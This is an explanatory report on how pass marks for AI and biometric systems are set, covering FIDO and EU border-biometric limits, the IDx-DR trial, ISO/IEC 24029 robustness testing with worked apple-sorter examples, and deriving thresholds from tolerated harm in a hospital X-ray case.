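Unlike FIDO, the Commission set no minimum sample size and no rule for handling chance variation. One missed match in 80 face verifications gives an error rate of 1.25%, which is above the limit, even though the next 500 travellers might pass without an error. The sample must be representative, but it comes from "border crossing points of choice", and a well-lit airport may give better results than a ferry port in the rain. The decision also sets a target of zero failed registrations. That target can encourage staff to capture better images, but it would be a poor pass mark because some people's fingerprints are too worn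 for any scanner to read.

The EU may yet reconsider whether the same accuracy values suit different databases. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/875* (2025) set 19 May 2025 as the start of a shared service for searching several EU databases with biometric data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for EU institutions, had commented on draft performance rules for this service in *Formelle Bemerkungen des EDSB zur Durchführungsverordnung der Kommission zur Festlegung von Leistungsanforderungen* (2021). Under the drafts, eu-LISA would assess the service within three years of its start and determine how far the same accuracy values must apply. The EDPS wanted the Commission to have a role in approving the values, since they can affect the daily work of national authorities. If the final rules kept the three-year deadline, the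 assessment is due by May 2028.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina. The IDx-DR system examines photographs of the retina in a general practice and decides, without a doctor reading them, whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, tested it at ten US practices. Abràmoff had founded the company that made the system, but the team set the trial's targets in advance. Sensitivity, the share of diseased patients that the system finds, had to exceed 85%. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease that it clears, had to exceed 82.5%.

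The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes who had not previously been diagnosed with the eye disease. An independent reading centre determined who had it, using more extensive photographs and scans than the system received. Among the 819 people whose results the team could analyse, the system's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%.

Both results exceeded the targets, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the system would have failed a rule that required the whole interval to lie above 85%. The sensitivity figure also excludes patients whose photographs the system could not read. That does little harm if the practice sends them to a specialist anyway, but a clinic with an older camera or less experienced staff may have many more such patients.

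The US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 and created a new class for such devices. The rule for that class requires makers to report sensitivity and specificity, test under the expected conditions of use, and measure how results vary with the operator and the camera. The rule sets no minimum, so the 85% target for one trial did not become a legal limit for later products.

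### What made these numbers possible

Each of these systems answers a question that has a right answer, so everyone can agree on what counts as an error. Errors are harder to define for software that summarises patient records, because two doctors may disagree about whether a sentence misrepresents the patient.

Someone also has to know the right answer independently of the system. This is easy for a FIDO laboratory, which registered the test subjects itself and knows whose finger is on the sensor. The eye trial needed expert graders and better images, which made its reference answers far more expensive. The border system has to rely partly on the guard's check.

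The test population must be described precisely enough for another tester to recruit a similar one. The FIDO Alliance requires 25–40% of subjects to be in each of three adult age groups, and men and women to each make up 40–60%. For the first two errors, it also requires 25–40% of subjects to be in each of three skin-tone groups. It prescribes the number of attempts and the calculation, and its staff check that different laboratories use comparable variations and fakes. Two laboratories that test the same fingerprint reader should therefore get similar, but not identical, results.

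The consequences of an error are also fairly similar within each task. A phone owner who is refused can usually enter a PIN, and a border guard can examine a traveller's passport. The FIDO Alliance requires more when the stakes rise. Its *Biometrics Certification Process Overview* makes a certified component optional for sign-in devices at the two lowest security levels and compulsory from the third level if the device uses biometrics. However, in none of the three cases is there a published calculation that derives the limit from the tolerated harm, as an aviation regulator might provide.

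A small change in the task can change the limit. In the stricter level of the selfie programme, the false reject limit is 7% if the software photographs the identity document, but 5% if it reads the picture from the document's chip. A photograph of a plastic card is usually worse than the digital original.

### Differences between people and devices

An average error rate can meet a limit even when the rate for one group of people is much higher. Suppose 90% of the comparisons at a border have a false match rate of 0.01% and the other 10%, all from one group, have a rate of 0.41%. The average is 0.05%, the Commission's figure, but false matches are 41 times as common in that group as in the rest.

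Differences of this size occur in real systems. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports NIST tests of 189 face-recognition algorithms on more than 18 million photographs. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100. They were generally highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. But several algorithms from China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, so the pattern also depended on the algorithm. Rates of missed matches varied less, often by a factor below three. The algorithms are several years old, and these figures do not describe current products.

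The FIDO Alliance offers an optional check for such differences. It requires at least 245 subjects and a false reject rate below 6% in every age, gender and skin-tone group. The limit is looser than the general 5% because each group may contain only about 50 people, and too many groups would fail a stricter limit by chance. The check does not cover false acceptances, the error for which NIST found the larger differences. The standard test is unlikely to reveal those differences either, because it pairs each subject with all the others. With equal numbers of men and women, about half the pairs are a man and a woman, whose faces are usually easier to tell apart than those of two brothers or two women of the same age and origin.

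A change of device can also invalidate a result. FIDO requires the vendor to list the permitted variations, such as a different thickness of glass over the sensor. The laboratory and the vendor agree on which variations to test, and FIDO approves the selection. A phone maker that fits thicker glass than the list allows can no longer rely on the certificate, even if the software is unchanged. The buyer of a certified system therefore has to compare the test with the intended use, including the cameras on site and the people who will stand in front of them, and ask for separate results wherever the two differ.

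## How ISO/IEC 24029 specifies robustness tests and thresholds

The FIDO Alliance has a table of limits for fingerprint readers. A buyer who finds no similar table for apple sorters can turn to the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which covers neural networks for any task. Its three parts share the title *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) gives an overview of the methods. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) explains how to prove robustness mathematically, and the draft of Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) explains how to measure it with statistics.

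ISO sells the complete texts. The free preview of Part 1 ends after the general remarks on statistical methods, before the individual metrics. The preview of Part 2 includes the properties that a proof can establish, but only the beginning of the chapter on which methods suit which networks. The Greek standards body ELOT has put the draft of Part 3 online. BSI (2026), the British standards body, issued the same draft for comment in February 2026, and voting on ISO/IEC's draft closed on 28 April. ISO/IEC still list Part 3 as under development.

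### From a goal to a decision

Part 1 divides the assessment into six steps. A team states its robustness goals, plans the tests, runs them, analyses the outcome, interprets the results and decides whether the system has met the objective. The team should set its metrics in the first step, before it collects any results. Other stakeholders may then review the goals and metrics, so a buyer can object to a weak test before anyone has paid for it.

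The goals have to be specific. ISO/IEC give the example of requiring a network to be robust to inputs unlike its training data, and point out that a network could meet this goal fully or not at all, depending on the input. For the apple sorter, such an input could be a photograph taken in half the usual light or a photograph of a tennis ball. A better goal would name the light level and the share of apples that the machine must still sort correctly.

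In the second step the team writes a testing protocol, which sets out the reasons for the tests, their design, the planned analysis and the way the team will keep records. ISO/IEC refer readers to the standard for clinical investigations of medical devices for a fuller list of contents. The team also chooses among three families of methods:

- Statistical methods measure performance on specified data sets. The packer could photograph 5,000 apples in two lights and count the errors, and another tester with the same photographs would get the same count.
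- Formal methods prove that a property holds for every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has tried.
- Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. The packer could run the machine for a week and ask the foreman whether the results are satisfactory. A different foreman might give a different answer.

ISO/IEC 24029 states that statistical and empirical methods usually have to be used together, and that each type of method covers only part of robustness. Tests seldom vary the inputs enough to guarantee anything, and proofs about large networks usually need approximations.

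For statistical methods, Part 1 lists four things to settle: the test data, the setting of the model, the metrics and the method for reaching a decision, which should be a suitable statistical test. Together with the thresholds that Part 1 attaches to the metrics, this list is close to the four parts of a criterion, but it adds the setting of the model, which includes the numerical precision of the network's calculations. A supplier that tests a high-precision version on a laboratory computer and installs a lower-precision one in the packing hall has not tested the model it sold.

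Part 1 is a technical report, so it only gives advice, and a supplier that sets no threshold does not breach it. The European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC (2023) adopted Part 1 in the same form. ISO/IEC call robustness evaluation "case-specific" because organisations need different goals and metrics.

### Proving that an answer cannot change

A colour photograph of only 10 by 10 pixels, with 256 possible values for each of three colours, can take 256³⁰⁰ forms, a number with more than 700 digits. No test can try them all, but a proof can cover a large set of them at once. Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 describes an approach in which the tester expresses the network and then the requirement mathematically, and applies a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

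A toy version of the apple sorter shows how this works. Suppose it uses two inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The first, x₁, is the darkness of the darkest spot on the skin, and x₂ is the firmness of the apple. The sorter computes

score = 0.6x₁ − 0.4x₂ + 0.1

and calls the apple bruised if the score is above zero. An apple with a darkness of 0.5 and a firmness of 0.4 gets 0.30 − 0.16 + 0.10 = 0.24, so the sorter rejects it.

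Each input can vary by up to r in either direction, because the lamp flickers and the firmness probe is imprecise. The score falls most when darkness drops by r and firmness rises by r, which lowers it by 0.6r + 0.4r = r. The score therefore stays above zero for every combination of changes within that radius as long as r is less than 0.24.

If r is 0.3, a counterexample exists. A darkness of 0.2 and a firmness of 0.7 give a score of −0.06, so the model classifies the bruised apple as sound.

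Real networks chain together many such sums, often with units between them that replace negative values with zero. Each unit can be in one of two states, so 50 units have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of states, about a quadrillion, and exact methods can become very slow. Faster methods, such as abstract interpretation, compute only a range guaranteed to contain every possible value, and that range can be too wide to be useful. Suppose unit A computes max(0, x), unit B computes max(0, x − 0.1), and the score is A − B. If x is between 0.3 and 0.7, A is between 0.3 and 0.7 and B is between 0.2 and 0.6. A method that uses only these two ranges gives a range of −0.3 to 0.5 for the score, which leaves its sign uncertain. The score is actually always 0.1 because A and B rise and fall by the same amount, so the network is stable even though the method's result is inconclusive.

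### What the radius refers to

The figure of 0.24 depends on the units. Suppose the supplier records darkness on a scale from 0 to 10. The apple's darkness is now 5, and the same sorter computes 0.06x₁ − 0.4x₂ + 0.1, which gives every apple the same score as before. But changing both inputs by r can now lower the score by only 0.46r, so the proven radius rises to 0.24 ÷ 0.46, or about 0.52.

The sorter has not become more robust. A change of 0.52 on the new darkness scale equals a change of 0.052 on the old one, so the larger radius covers much less lamp flicker, though it covers more error in the firmness probe. If a contract required "a proven radius of at least 0.5", the original version would fail and the rescaled one would pass.

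ISO/IEC 24029 addresses part of this problem. Under the standard, a stability criterion must state the range of inputs and outputs to which it applies, and a comparison of two networks is accurate only if both perform the same task and the tester checks the same objective on the same domain. A buyer who follows these rules would notice that 0.24 and 0.52 refer to different sets of inputs. The rules do not help the buyer decide whether 0.24 is large enough. If the firmness probe can be wrong by 0.3, for example, 0.24 is too small, and the proof does not cover the conditions in the packing hall.

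The proof is also local, meaning that it applies to only one input, here a single apple. ISO/IEC give the example of a photograph of a car that the model must still classify as a car after any rotation of up to five degrees, and note that the guarantee does not extend to other photographs. A global property holds for all valid inputs. It is easier to state when each input variable has a meaning of its own, as in a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, than for an image, where a single pixel means little.

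To judge the whole sorter, the buyer would have to repeat the local proof for many apples and compare the percentage that are stable with a threshold. Suppose the method proves stability for 4,700 of 5,000 apples, finds counterexamples for 100 and gets no result for 200. Then between 94% and 98% of the apples are stable. A threshold of 95% would not settle whether the sorter passes unless the criterion also specified how to count inconclusive results.

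### The properties that Part 2 covers

The worked example concerns stability, the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change. ISO/IEC 24029 allows a tester to ask either a closed or an open question about stability. In a closed question, the tester sets a limit and asks, for example, whether the output stays the same for all input changes up to 0.1. In an open question, the tester asks for the largest range of changes over which the output stays the same, which was 0.24 in the toy example. Stability suits tasks in which the network picks a category.

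Sensitivity is how much the output varies. It suits a network that predicts a quantity, such as an apple's sugar content, where nobody expects the output to stay exactly the same. A sensitivity criterion must name the domain and the permitted variation. If both inputs of the toy sorter can move by 0.1 on their original scales, its score can move by at most 0.1, so it would meet a limit of 0.15. A note in the standard describes a more sensitive network as less likely to change its outputs when the input changes are informative. This contradicts the standard's definition and is probably a slip.

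Relevance concerns how the inputs rank by their influence on the output. A network might recognise vehicles correctly but rely on the road surface, and a relevance check could test whether the most influential pixels lie on the wheels. The ranking can also depend on units. In the toy sorter, darkness has a weight of 0.6 and firmness 0.4 on the original scales, so ranking the inputs by weight puts darkness first. After the rescaling, the weights are 0.06 and 0.4, and firmness comes first. ISO/IEC accept that experts may disagree about which ranking is right and recommend agreeing in advance on how to settle disputes, for example by a vote.

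Reachability concerns what happens over many steps. Suppose the sorter adjusts its own lamp after each photograph. Each adjustment may be small and sensible, but together they could darken the hall until bruises are invisible. A reachability property specifies states that the system must avoid, or goals that it must reach. The tester needs a model of how the surroundings respond, and a proof based on a poor model of the lamp is little evidence of how the real one will behave. If the model includes chance, the result is a probability, and someone has to decide how high it may be.

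The available methods depend on the network's design. ISO/IEC 24029 describes proofs for several types of network, including transformers, the design behind most current language models. It identifies a transformer's self-attention layers, which weigh the parts of a text against one another, as the hardest part to verify. The supplier of a large text-summarising system is therefore more likely to rely on the statistical methods in Part 3.

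### Duties over the life of a system

Under the draft of Part 3, robustness testing runs from before the system is built until it is retired. The middle column below lists ISO/IEC's requirements, and the right-hand column lists their recommendations.

| Stage | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Document the robustness objectives and metrics; set thresholds and justify them | Describe the expected disturbances, their variability and their intensity |
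| Design and development | Describe the data; set new thresholds for newly discovered risks | |
| Verification and validation | Test each part of the domain against its own threshold; test perturbations separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations | Keep the content of the test data independent of the training data |
| Deployment | Consider the effect of changed arithmetic in any assessment of new hardware or software | Check that such changes do not violate the thresholds |
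| Operation | Regularly collect representative data and test against the same thresholds | |
| Continuous learning, if the network keeps learning in use | Test the updated network on both the old and the new data, and keep the results | |
| Re-evaluation, if planned | Repeat the original tests; document how the network and its domain have changed | Use data that represent the domain as it is now |
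| Retirement | | Run a final assessment to help those who design the replacement |

The rule on combinations is useful because two mild problems can be severe together. The apple sorter might lose two points in half the light and two with dust on the lens, but 15 when both occur. A supplier that tested them separately could report that both losses were below a three-point threshold. The draft lets the supplier decide which combinations are "meaningful", so the buyer should say whether dust and poor light occur together in the hall.

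Deployment can affect robustness because factories often run a network on cheaper hardware that rounds its numbers. Suppose a chip stores the toy sorter's weights and constant only as multiples of 0.25. The weights 0.6 and 0.4 both become 0.5, and the constant 0.1 becomes 0. On the original scales, the same apple now scores 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05. The sorter still classifies it as bruised, but the proven radius has shrunk from 0.24 to 0.05. Testing only unperturbed apples could fail to reveal this loss of robustness.

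The same thresholds apply once the system is in operation. ISO/IEC 24029 leaves the frequency of the tests to the organisation's risk assessment and states only that high-risk systems need more frequent tests. This is still stricter than a single acceptance test, because a supplier cannot conform by showing results from three years ago.

If an organisation sets no threshold at inception, it must set one during design and development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". This exception weakens the early deadline, because a developer can measure the system before choosing the threshold, as long as it sets it before the formal assessment.

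A developer can also adjust the domain during development, which is often reasonable because nobody foresees every condition at the start. But if the sorter does badly at half the normal light level, the developer could restrict the domain to normal light. A buyer can guard against both practices by asking for the domain and the thresholds in writing before the first trial run, and for a reason for each later change.

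### Inside and outside the domain

ISO/IEC call robustness "in-domain" when it concerns unusual conditions within the intended use, and "out-of-distribution" when it concerns inputs from outside that use or the same kinds of input in different proportions. For the speech recogniser built for Germany, a technical term borrowed from English is rare but within the domain, whereas Austrian German is outside it. ISO/IEC stress that testing the system on Austrian speakers tells users what to expect if they use it outside its domain, but does not mean that it is designed for those speakers.

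The domain's boundary therefore affects how a failure should be interpreted. If the apple sorter fails in half the usual light, the supplier has sold a machine that does not do its job if the domain includes that light level, but if the domain covers only normal light, the failure is a limitation to warn about in the manual.

The draft does not use the distinction consistently. One passage counts a changed mix of male and female speakers as out-of-distribution, but robustness to such shifts is described under the heading for in-domain robustness. The threshold rule for performance drops compares in-domain with out-of-domain data, but the draft's instructions elsewhere are to measure the drop from perturbations inside the domain. A contract is safer if it states the condition, such as "half the usual light", instead of relying on either label.

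The test data have to isolate that condition. One option is to photograph each apple twice, once in each light, so that only the light differs. ISO/IEC call this a minimal pair. Another is to compare two separate sets of photographs, for example from a bright hall and a dim one. The main difference between the sets must be the condition under test. If the dim hall also packs a variety with darker skin, the measured drop will combine the effects of light and variety without showing how much each contributed.

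The draft accepts organisational measures, such as handing control to an operator when the input looks wrong, so a system need not cope with every condition itself. The tester can then measure whether the system detects the problem. For example, an apple sorter that cannot work in the dark may be robust enough for a packer with staff nearby if it stops the belt whenever the light fails. The same machine would not be robust enough for a hall that runs unattended at night.

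### The methods and their pass marks

The draft describes five ways of assessing robustness. Only three of them have a threshold that decides whether a system passes.

| Method | What the tester measures | Role of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Difference in performance between normal and changed conditions | Passes if below the threshold |
| Targeted test | Share of test cases that fail a specific test | Passes if below the threshold |
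| Statistical reliability engineering | Estimated probability that the network violates a robustness property | Passes if below a critical probability |
| Separability | Estimated lower bound on the smallest change that alters an answer | Comparison of models |
| Curvature | How simple the shape formed by the network's outputs is | Comparison of models |

The performance drop and the failure rate of a targeted test can lead to opposite decisions about the same results. The apple sorter in the first example lost 4.5 percentage points of accuracy when the light was halved, but gave 9.5% of the apples a different answer. With a limit of 5 for each measure, it would pass on the drop and fail on the targeted test. New correct answers offset new errors in the drop, whereas a test for unchanged answers counts both as failures. A packer who cares about the total number of bad apples in a box would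 choose the drop, while an inspector who needs the same apple to get the same verdict twice would choose the targeted test.

Targeted tests often need no labels, because the tester only compares two outputs. ISO/IEC 24029 describes tests from CheckList, a method for testing systems that process text. A tester can swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or add a random web address to a social media post, and check whether the answer stays the same. For a system that judges whether a text is positive or negative, the tester can add a positive phrase and check that the system's confidence in "positive" does not fall by more than a set amount. That test has one threshold for how far the confidence may fall in a single text and another for the share of texts that may fail.

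In statistical reliability engineering, the tester samples changes from a range of possible ones, rather than choosing them individually, and estimates how often they break a property. If each input to the toy sorter, on its original scales, can move by up to 0.3 in either direction, with every combination equally likely, the possible changes form a square with sides of 0.6 and an area of 0.36. The score turns negative only in one corner, a triangle with sides of 0.10 and 0.15 along the edges and an area of 0.0075. The probability of a wrong answer is 0.0075 ÷ 0.36, or about 2.1%.

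The sorter would meet a critical probability of 5% but fail one of 1%. A formal method applied to the same range would return a counterexample, which is also correct. The estimate is useful if the lamp and the probe vary at random, but not if a grower can tamper with both. The 2.1% also rests on the assumption that large changes are as common as small ones, which the tester would have to check in the hall.

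Rare failures need more elaborate sampling. A tester who tried changes at random would need billions of attempts to see failures with a probability of one in a billion. Multi-level splitting, one of the techniques in the draft, estimates that probability in stages. For example, one change in ten might bring the score close to the limit, and one in ten of those might bring it closer still. Over nine such stages, the probabilities multiply to one in a billion, but the tester needs only enough samples to estimate each stage. ISO/IEC point out that such methods can explore the whole range of inputs and find counterexamples, but cannot give the guarantee of a proof.

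The same chapter of the draft describes measures of uncertainty, which need more caution than the draft gives them. One is Shannon entropy, which is low when a network puts nearly all its confidence in one answer. A network that splits its confidence equally between "sound" and "bruised" has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is 99% confident has about 0.08 bits. ISO/IEC treat lower entropy as a sign of higher robustness. But a sorter that labels every apple "sound" with complete confidence has an entropy of zero, so low entropy is weak evidence of robustness unless the tester also checks whether the answers are right.

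For separability and curvature, ISO/IEC recommend comparing models and not using the result "in isolation as an absolute assessment". The separability method in the draft estimates how steeply the output can change near an input. In the toy sorter, the score changes by at most 1 for each unit that both inputs move, so a score of 0.24 gives a radius of 0.24. For a real network, the tester estimates the steepness from samples and may miss the steepest place, which would make the radius look larger than it is. Curvature methods rest on the assumption that a robust network's outputs have a simple shape. A packer cannot learn from either result how many apples the machine will get wrong. A supplier may reasonably use them to choose between two of its own designs, but a buyer should not accept either as a pass mark.

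### What a threshold set in advance secures

The draft requires the organisation to set all three pass marks before the assessment, based on the task, domain, specific use case, context, existing knowledge and good practice. ISO/IEC supply no value for any of the three.

The rule is still useful because the supplier must commit to a threshold before the test and document the domain, the choice of test data, any tools that generated or altered the data, and its reasons for the threshold. An auditor can use these records to repeat the test, and a buyer can ask why the limit for halved lighting is twice the limit for dust.

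But a supplier could set a limit of 40 points for the apple sorter, give written reasons for it, and pass with a drop of 35. The draft requires a justification but doesn't say what would make it adequate, and no one outside the organisation has to approve it. Part 1 mentions stakeholder approval only as a possibility. For a new task, there may also be little existing knowledge or good practice to draw on.

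A standard that covers all neural networks cannot sensibly set a single threshold, but it could require the developer to base the threshold on how much harm is tolerable, or require someone other than the developer to approve it.

The draft's pass rule also does not account for chance, because a system counts as robust if the measured value is below the threshold, however small the test. Part 1 recommends a statistical test for the decision, and a buyer who uses Part 3 should add a rule on the margin of error, as the FIDO Alliance does.

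Some systems fall partly or wholly outside the series. For measures of performance on language tasks, the draft refers to a document that was still an approved project, so suppliers of text systems have less guidance than suppliers of image classifiers. The series covers neural networks, but a bank may score loan applicants with decision trees, which reach a result through a chain of yes-or-no questions. A tester can measure a performance drop or a failure rate for such a system in the same way, because neither calculation depends on the system's internal structure. The bank can write the procedure into its contract, but it would have to spell out the steps. If the contract only cited the standard, the supplier could argue that none of it applies because it was written for neural networks.

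## Deriving a robustness threshold from the harm that can be tolerated

The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires developers to set a threshold before the test but gives no method for finding one. A team can start with the harm a failure causes, decide how much harm is tolerable, and work back to the error rate that would cause that amount.

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a system that examines chest X-rays and flags collapsed lungs, so that a radiologist looks at those scans first. A collapsed lung can quickly become life-threatening, and at busy times a radiologist may not reach an unflagged scan for hours. At present, human readers pick out the urgent scans.

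### From a tolerated total to a threshold

The procedure has six steps. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Answer for the X-ray system |
|---|---|
| Name the failure and its harm | The system does not flag a collapsed lung, and the patient waits in the ordinary queue |
| Estimate the exposure | 100,000 scans a year, of which 2,000 show a collapsed lung |
| Choose a comparator | The current readers, who miss 200 of the 2,000 |
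| Set a tolerated total | 200 misses a year |
| Divide the total among conditions | Some misses for standard scanners, the rest for portable ones |
| Add a minimum for each condition | On portable scans, the system must find at least 85% of cases |

The exposure is the number of occasions on which the failure could happen. For misses, this is the 2,000 scans that show a collapsed lung, and for false alarms it is the other 98,000.

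The tolerated total depends heavily on the comparator. Almost any system would be an improvement if the hospital had no readers sorting the scans. Using the hospital's best reader as the comparator, who misses only 5% of cases, would set the tolerated total at 100. The hospital chooses its readers' combined record because the system would take over their job and because it has decided that patients as a whole should be no worse off than now.

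The model misses 6% of collapsed lungs on standard scanners. The hospital also has portable scanners, which staff wheel to the bedside, and their images are often poorer. The misses on standard scanners use up part of the total, and the portable scans may use the rest:

lowest acceptable sensitivity on portable scans = 1 − (tolerated total − misses on standard scanners) ÷ cases on portable scanners

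Sensitivity, as before, is the share of real cases that the system finds. If 10% of the cases come from portable scanners, the other 1,800 cases produce 108 misses. That leaves 92 misses for the 200 portable cases, so a sensitivity of 54% would be enough. The result changes with the share of portable cases:

| Share of cases from portable scanners | Misses on standard scanners | Misses left for portable scanners | Lowest acceptable sensitivity on portable scans |
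|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (80 cases) | 115 | 85 | None, since the system could miss all 80 |
| 10% (200 cases) | 108 | 92 | 54% |
| 25% (500 cases) | 90 | 110 | 78% |
| 50% (1,000 cases) | 60 | 140 | 86% |

The model's sensitivity could drop by 40 percentage points, from 94% to 54%, and stay within the tolerated total in a hospital with 10% portable cases, but by only 8 points in one with 50%. A supplier who quoted the same permitted drop to both hospitals would mislead at least one, even though the model, the perturbation and the tolerated total are the same in both.

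### Why the total needs a minimum beside it

The current readers find 85% of the collapsed lungs on portable scans. In the hospital where 10% of cases are portable, they therefore miss 30 of those 200 cases and 170 of the 1,800 others. A system that just meets the total would change who bears the misses:

| | Current readers | System with 54% on portable scans | System with 85% on portable scans |
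|---|---|---|---|
| Misses on standard scanners | 170 | 108 | 108 |
| Misses on portable scanners | 30 | 92 | 30 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 138 |

The system with a sensitivity of 54% on portable scans would miss 62 fewer patients on standard scanners but 62 more on portable ones. Staff use portable scanners largely for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, so the extra delays would fall on some of the sickest people in the hospital. Their chance of being missed would rise from 15% to 46%, with no benefit to them. The total number of misses doesn't reflect this because it counts every miss equally. Requiring a sensitivity of at least 85% on portable scans prevents this harm.

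A minimum can rule out a system that would reduce the total number of delayed patients. Suppose another model finds 98% of cases on standard scanners and 70% on portable ones. It would miss 36 and 60 cases respectively. The total of 96 is less than half the present number, yet the minimum would exclude the model. The hospital could instead use the model only on standard scanners and leave portable scans to the current readers, which would reduce the misses to 66. When a model fails a minimum, the hospital can therefore consider narrowing its use instead of rejecting it entirely.

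The limit for portable scans is the stricter of the two figures. In this example, that is the 85% minimum when fewer than about 44% of cases come from portable scanners, and the figure based on the total when the share is higher. A hospital where 50% of cases come from portable scanners would need 86%.

That second hospital should also check the standard scanners. If its readers miss 200 cases in all and 150 of those are on portable scanners, they miss 50 of the 1,000 cases on standard scanners, a sensitivity of 95%. The model's sensitivity there is 94%, so it would miss ten more. The hospital might accept this in exchange for ten fewer misses on portable scans, but it would have to decide this openly, because the total would still be 200 and wouldn't show the change.

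The criterion should also state the assumed share of portable cases. If the first hospital opened a large intensive-care ward and its share of portable cases rose from 10% to 50%, a system with 85% sensitivity on portable scans would miss 210 cases a year, exceeding the tolerated total even though nobody had changed the model.

### The judgements inside the calculation

The hospital's calculation contains several decisions about whose harm counts and how much. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four such choices in any evaluation of performance: which measures to use, how to balance them, which data to measure them on, and what result to accept. Its example is software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of moles.

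They begin with an app whose makers claimed "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare that a program could score about as well by calling every mole harmless. According to the headline of the news report they cite, the figure is for "ruling out cancer", so it may be a different measure, such as the share of all-clear results that are correct.

Accuracy also gives a missed melanoma and a false alarm equal weight. A developer can instead multiply the penalty for one type of error by a chosen weight. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that using such a weight assumes that people can trade a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, which some ethicists dispute. But a hospital makes this trade-off even if it never names a weight. Suppose it could make the X-ray system flag scans more readily, which would find 20 more collapsed lungs a year but raise 980 more false alarms,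 one for every hundred scans without a collapsed lung. If the hospital accepts this change, it treats one missed case as at least as bad as 49 false alarms, and if it refuses, it gives a missed case a lower weight.

Two models can have the same combined score but a different balance of missed cases and false alarms. The F1 score, for example, is twice the product of recall (sensitivity) and precision (the share of alarms that are correct), divided by their sum. Suppose two melanoma detectors each examine 100 people with the disease among many without it. One has a recall of 90% and a precision of 60%, so it misses 10 melanomas and sends 60 healthy people to a dermatologist. The other has a recall of 60% and a precision of 90%, so it misses 40 melanomas and sends about 7 healthy people. Both have an F1 score of 0.72. Separate thresholds for recall and precision would reveal the difference.

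The choice of test data determines which patients influence the score. Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of certain groups the same in the training and test data. Doing this for several characteristics at once requires a very large collection or an approximation. An approximate sample of X-rays might contain the right share of women and the right share of portable scans, but hardly any portable scans of women, so a poor result for those patients would go unnoticed.

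The acceptance threshold depends on what the software is used for. In the researchers' example, a dermatologist checks high-risk patients every year, while other people see one only if their general practitioner notices a suspicious mole. They argue that software replacing the dermatologist would have to outperform dermatologists, but software that only assisted the general practitioner could be less accurate. Software that only decides who sees the dermatologist first might be acceptable even if it performed worse than the procedure it replaces. An entirely new procedure has no existing one to compare it with, so those responsible have to judge the potential harm directly.

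The requirement that a replacement outperform dermatologists is debatable. If it were only as good as they are but assessed patients six months sooner, many patients would benefit. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also mention reasons to hold software to a higher standard than people, including possible bias and the difficulty of contesting its decisions. They analyse one use case and do not measure how developers make these choices, but they show that no supplier can avoid them. They conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work for the AI Act's high-risk systems.

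### Graded targets in aviation and industry

Engineers in older fields set numerical limits on the probability of a failure according to its consequences. Under guidance for certifying large passenger aircraft, a system failure that could destroy the aircraft may have an average probability of at most 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for a failure that could seriously injure or kill a few people, and 10⁻⁵ for one that mainly adds to the crew's workload and reduces safety margins.

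The first figure came from a division much like the hospital's. Experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with aircraft systems causing about one in ten of these. The authorities therefore wanted new designs to have no more than one serious accident caused by aircraft systems per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this severity and divided this limit equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each. The guidance acknowledges that the figure of 100 was arbitrary, but anyone can see where it enters the calculation and dispute it.

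The standard IEC 61508 applies similar reasoning to electrical and electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as closing a gas valve when the pressure gets too high. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on such a function working correctly. The standard has four safety integrity levels, with different limits for functions that people need at most once a year and those in frequent or continuous use:

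| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed, for rarely used functions | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every ten years and would kill a worker each time unless a valve closed. If the company tolerates one such death in 5,000 years, the valve may fail to close at most once in 500 rises, which corresponds to level 2. An identical valve on a tank of cold water might need no level. The level depends on the function and the consequences of its failure, so it is the same whether the designer uses a relay, a computer program or a neural network.

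If all its cases came from standard scanners, the X-ray system would miss 120 collapsed lungs a year, or about one every 73 hours. This hourly rate is more than 1,000 times the upper end of level 1. The hospital could still reasonably buy the system, because its current readers do worse, but it should not rely on the system as the only protection against a fatal delay.

### How far the targets carry over to learned systems

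A tolerable rate of harm applies to a learned system as to any other, but it is difficult to show that the system meets it. Engineers can estimate how often a relay fails from records of many similar relays. For conventional software, IEC 61508 relies on development and checking practices that become stricter with each safety integrity level, and the checks compare the program with a written specification. Nobody can write such a specification for the patterns of pixels that make up a collapsed lung, which is why developers use machine learning for the task.

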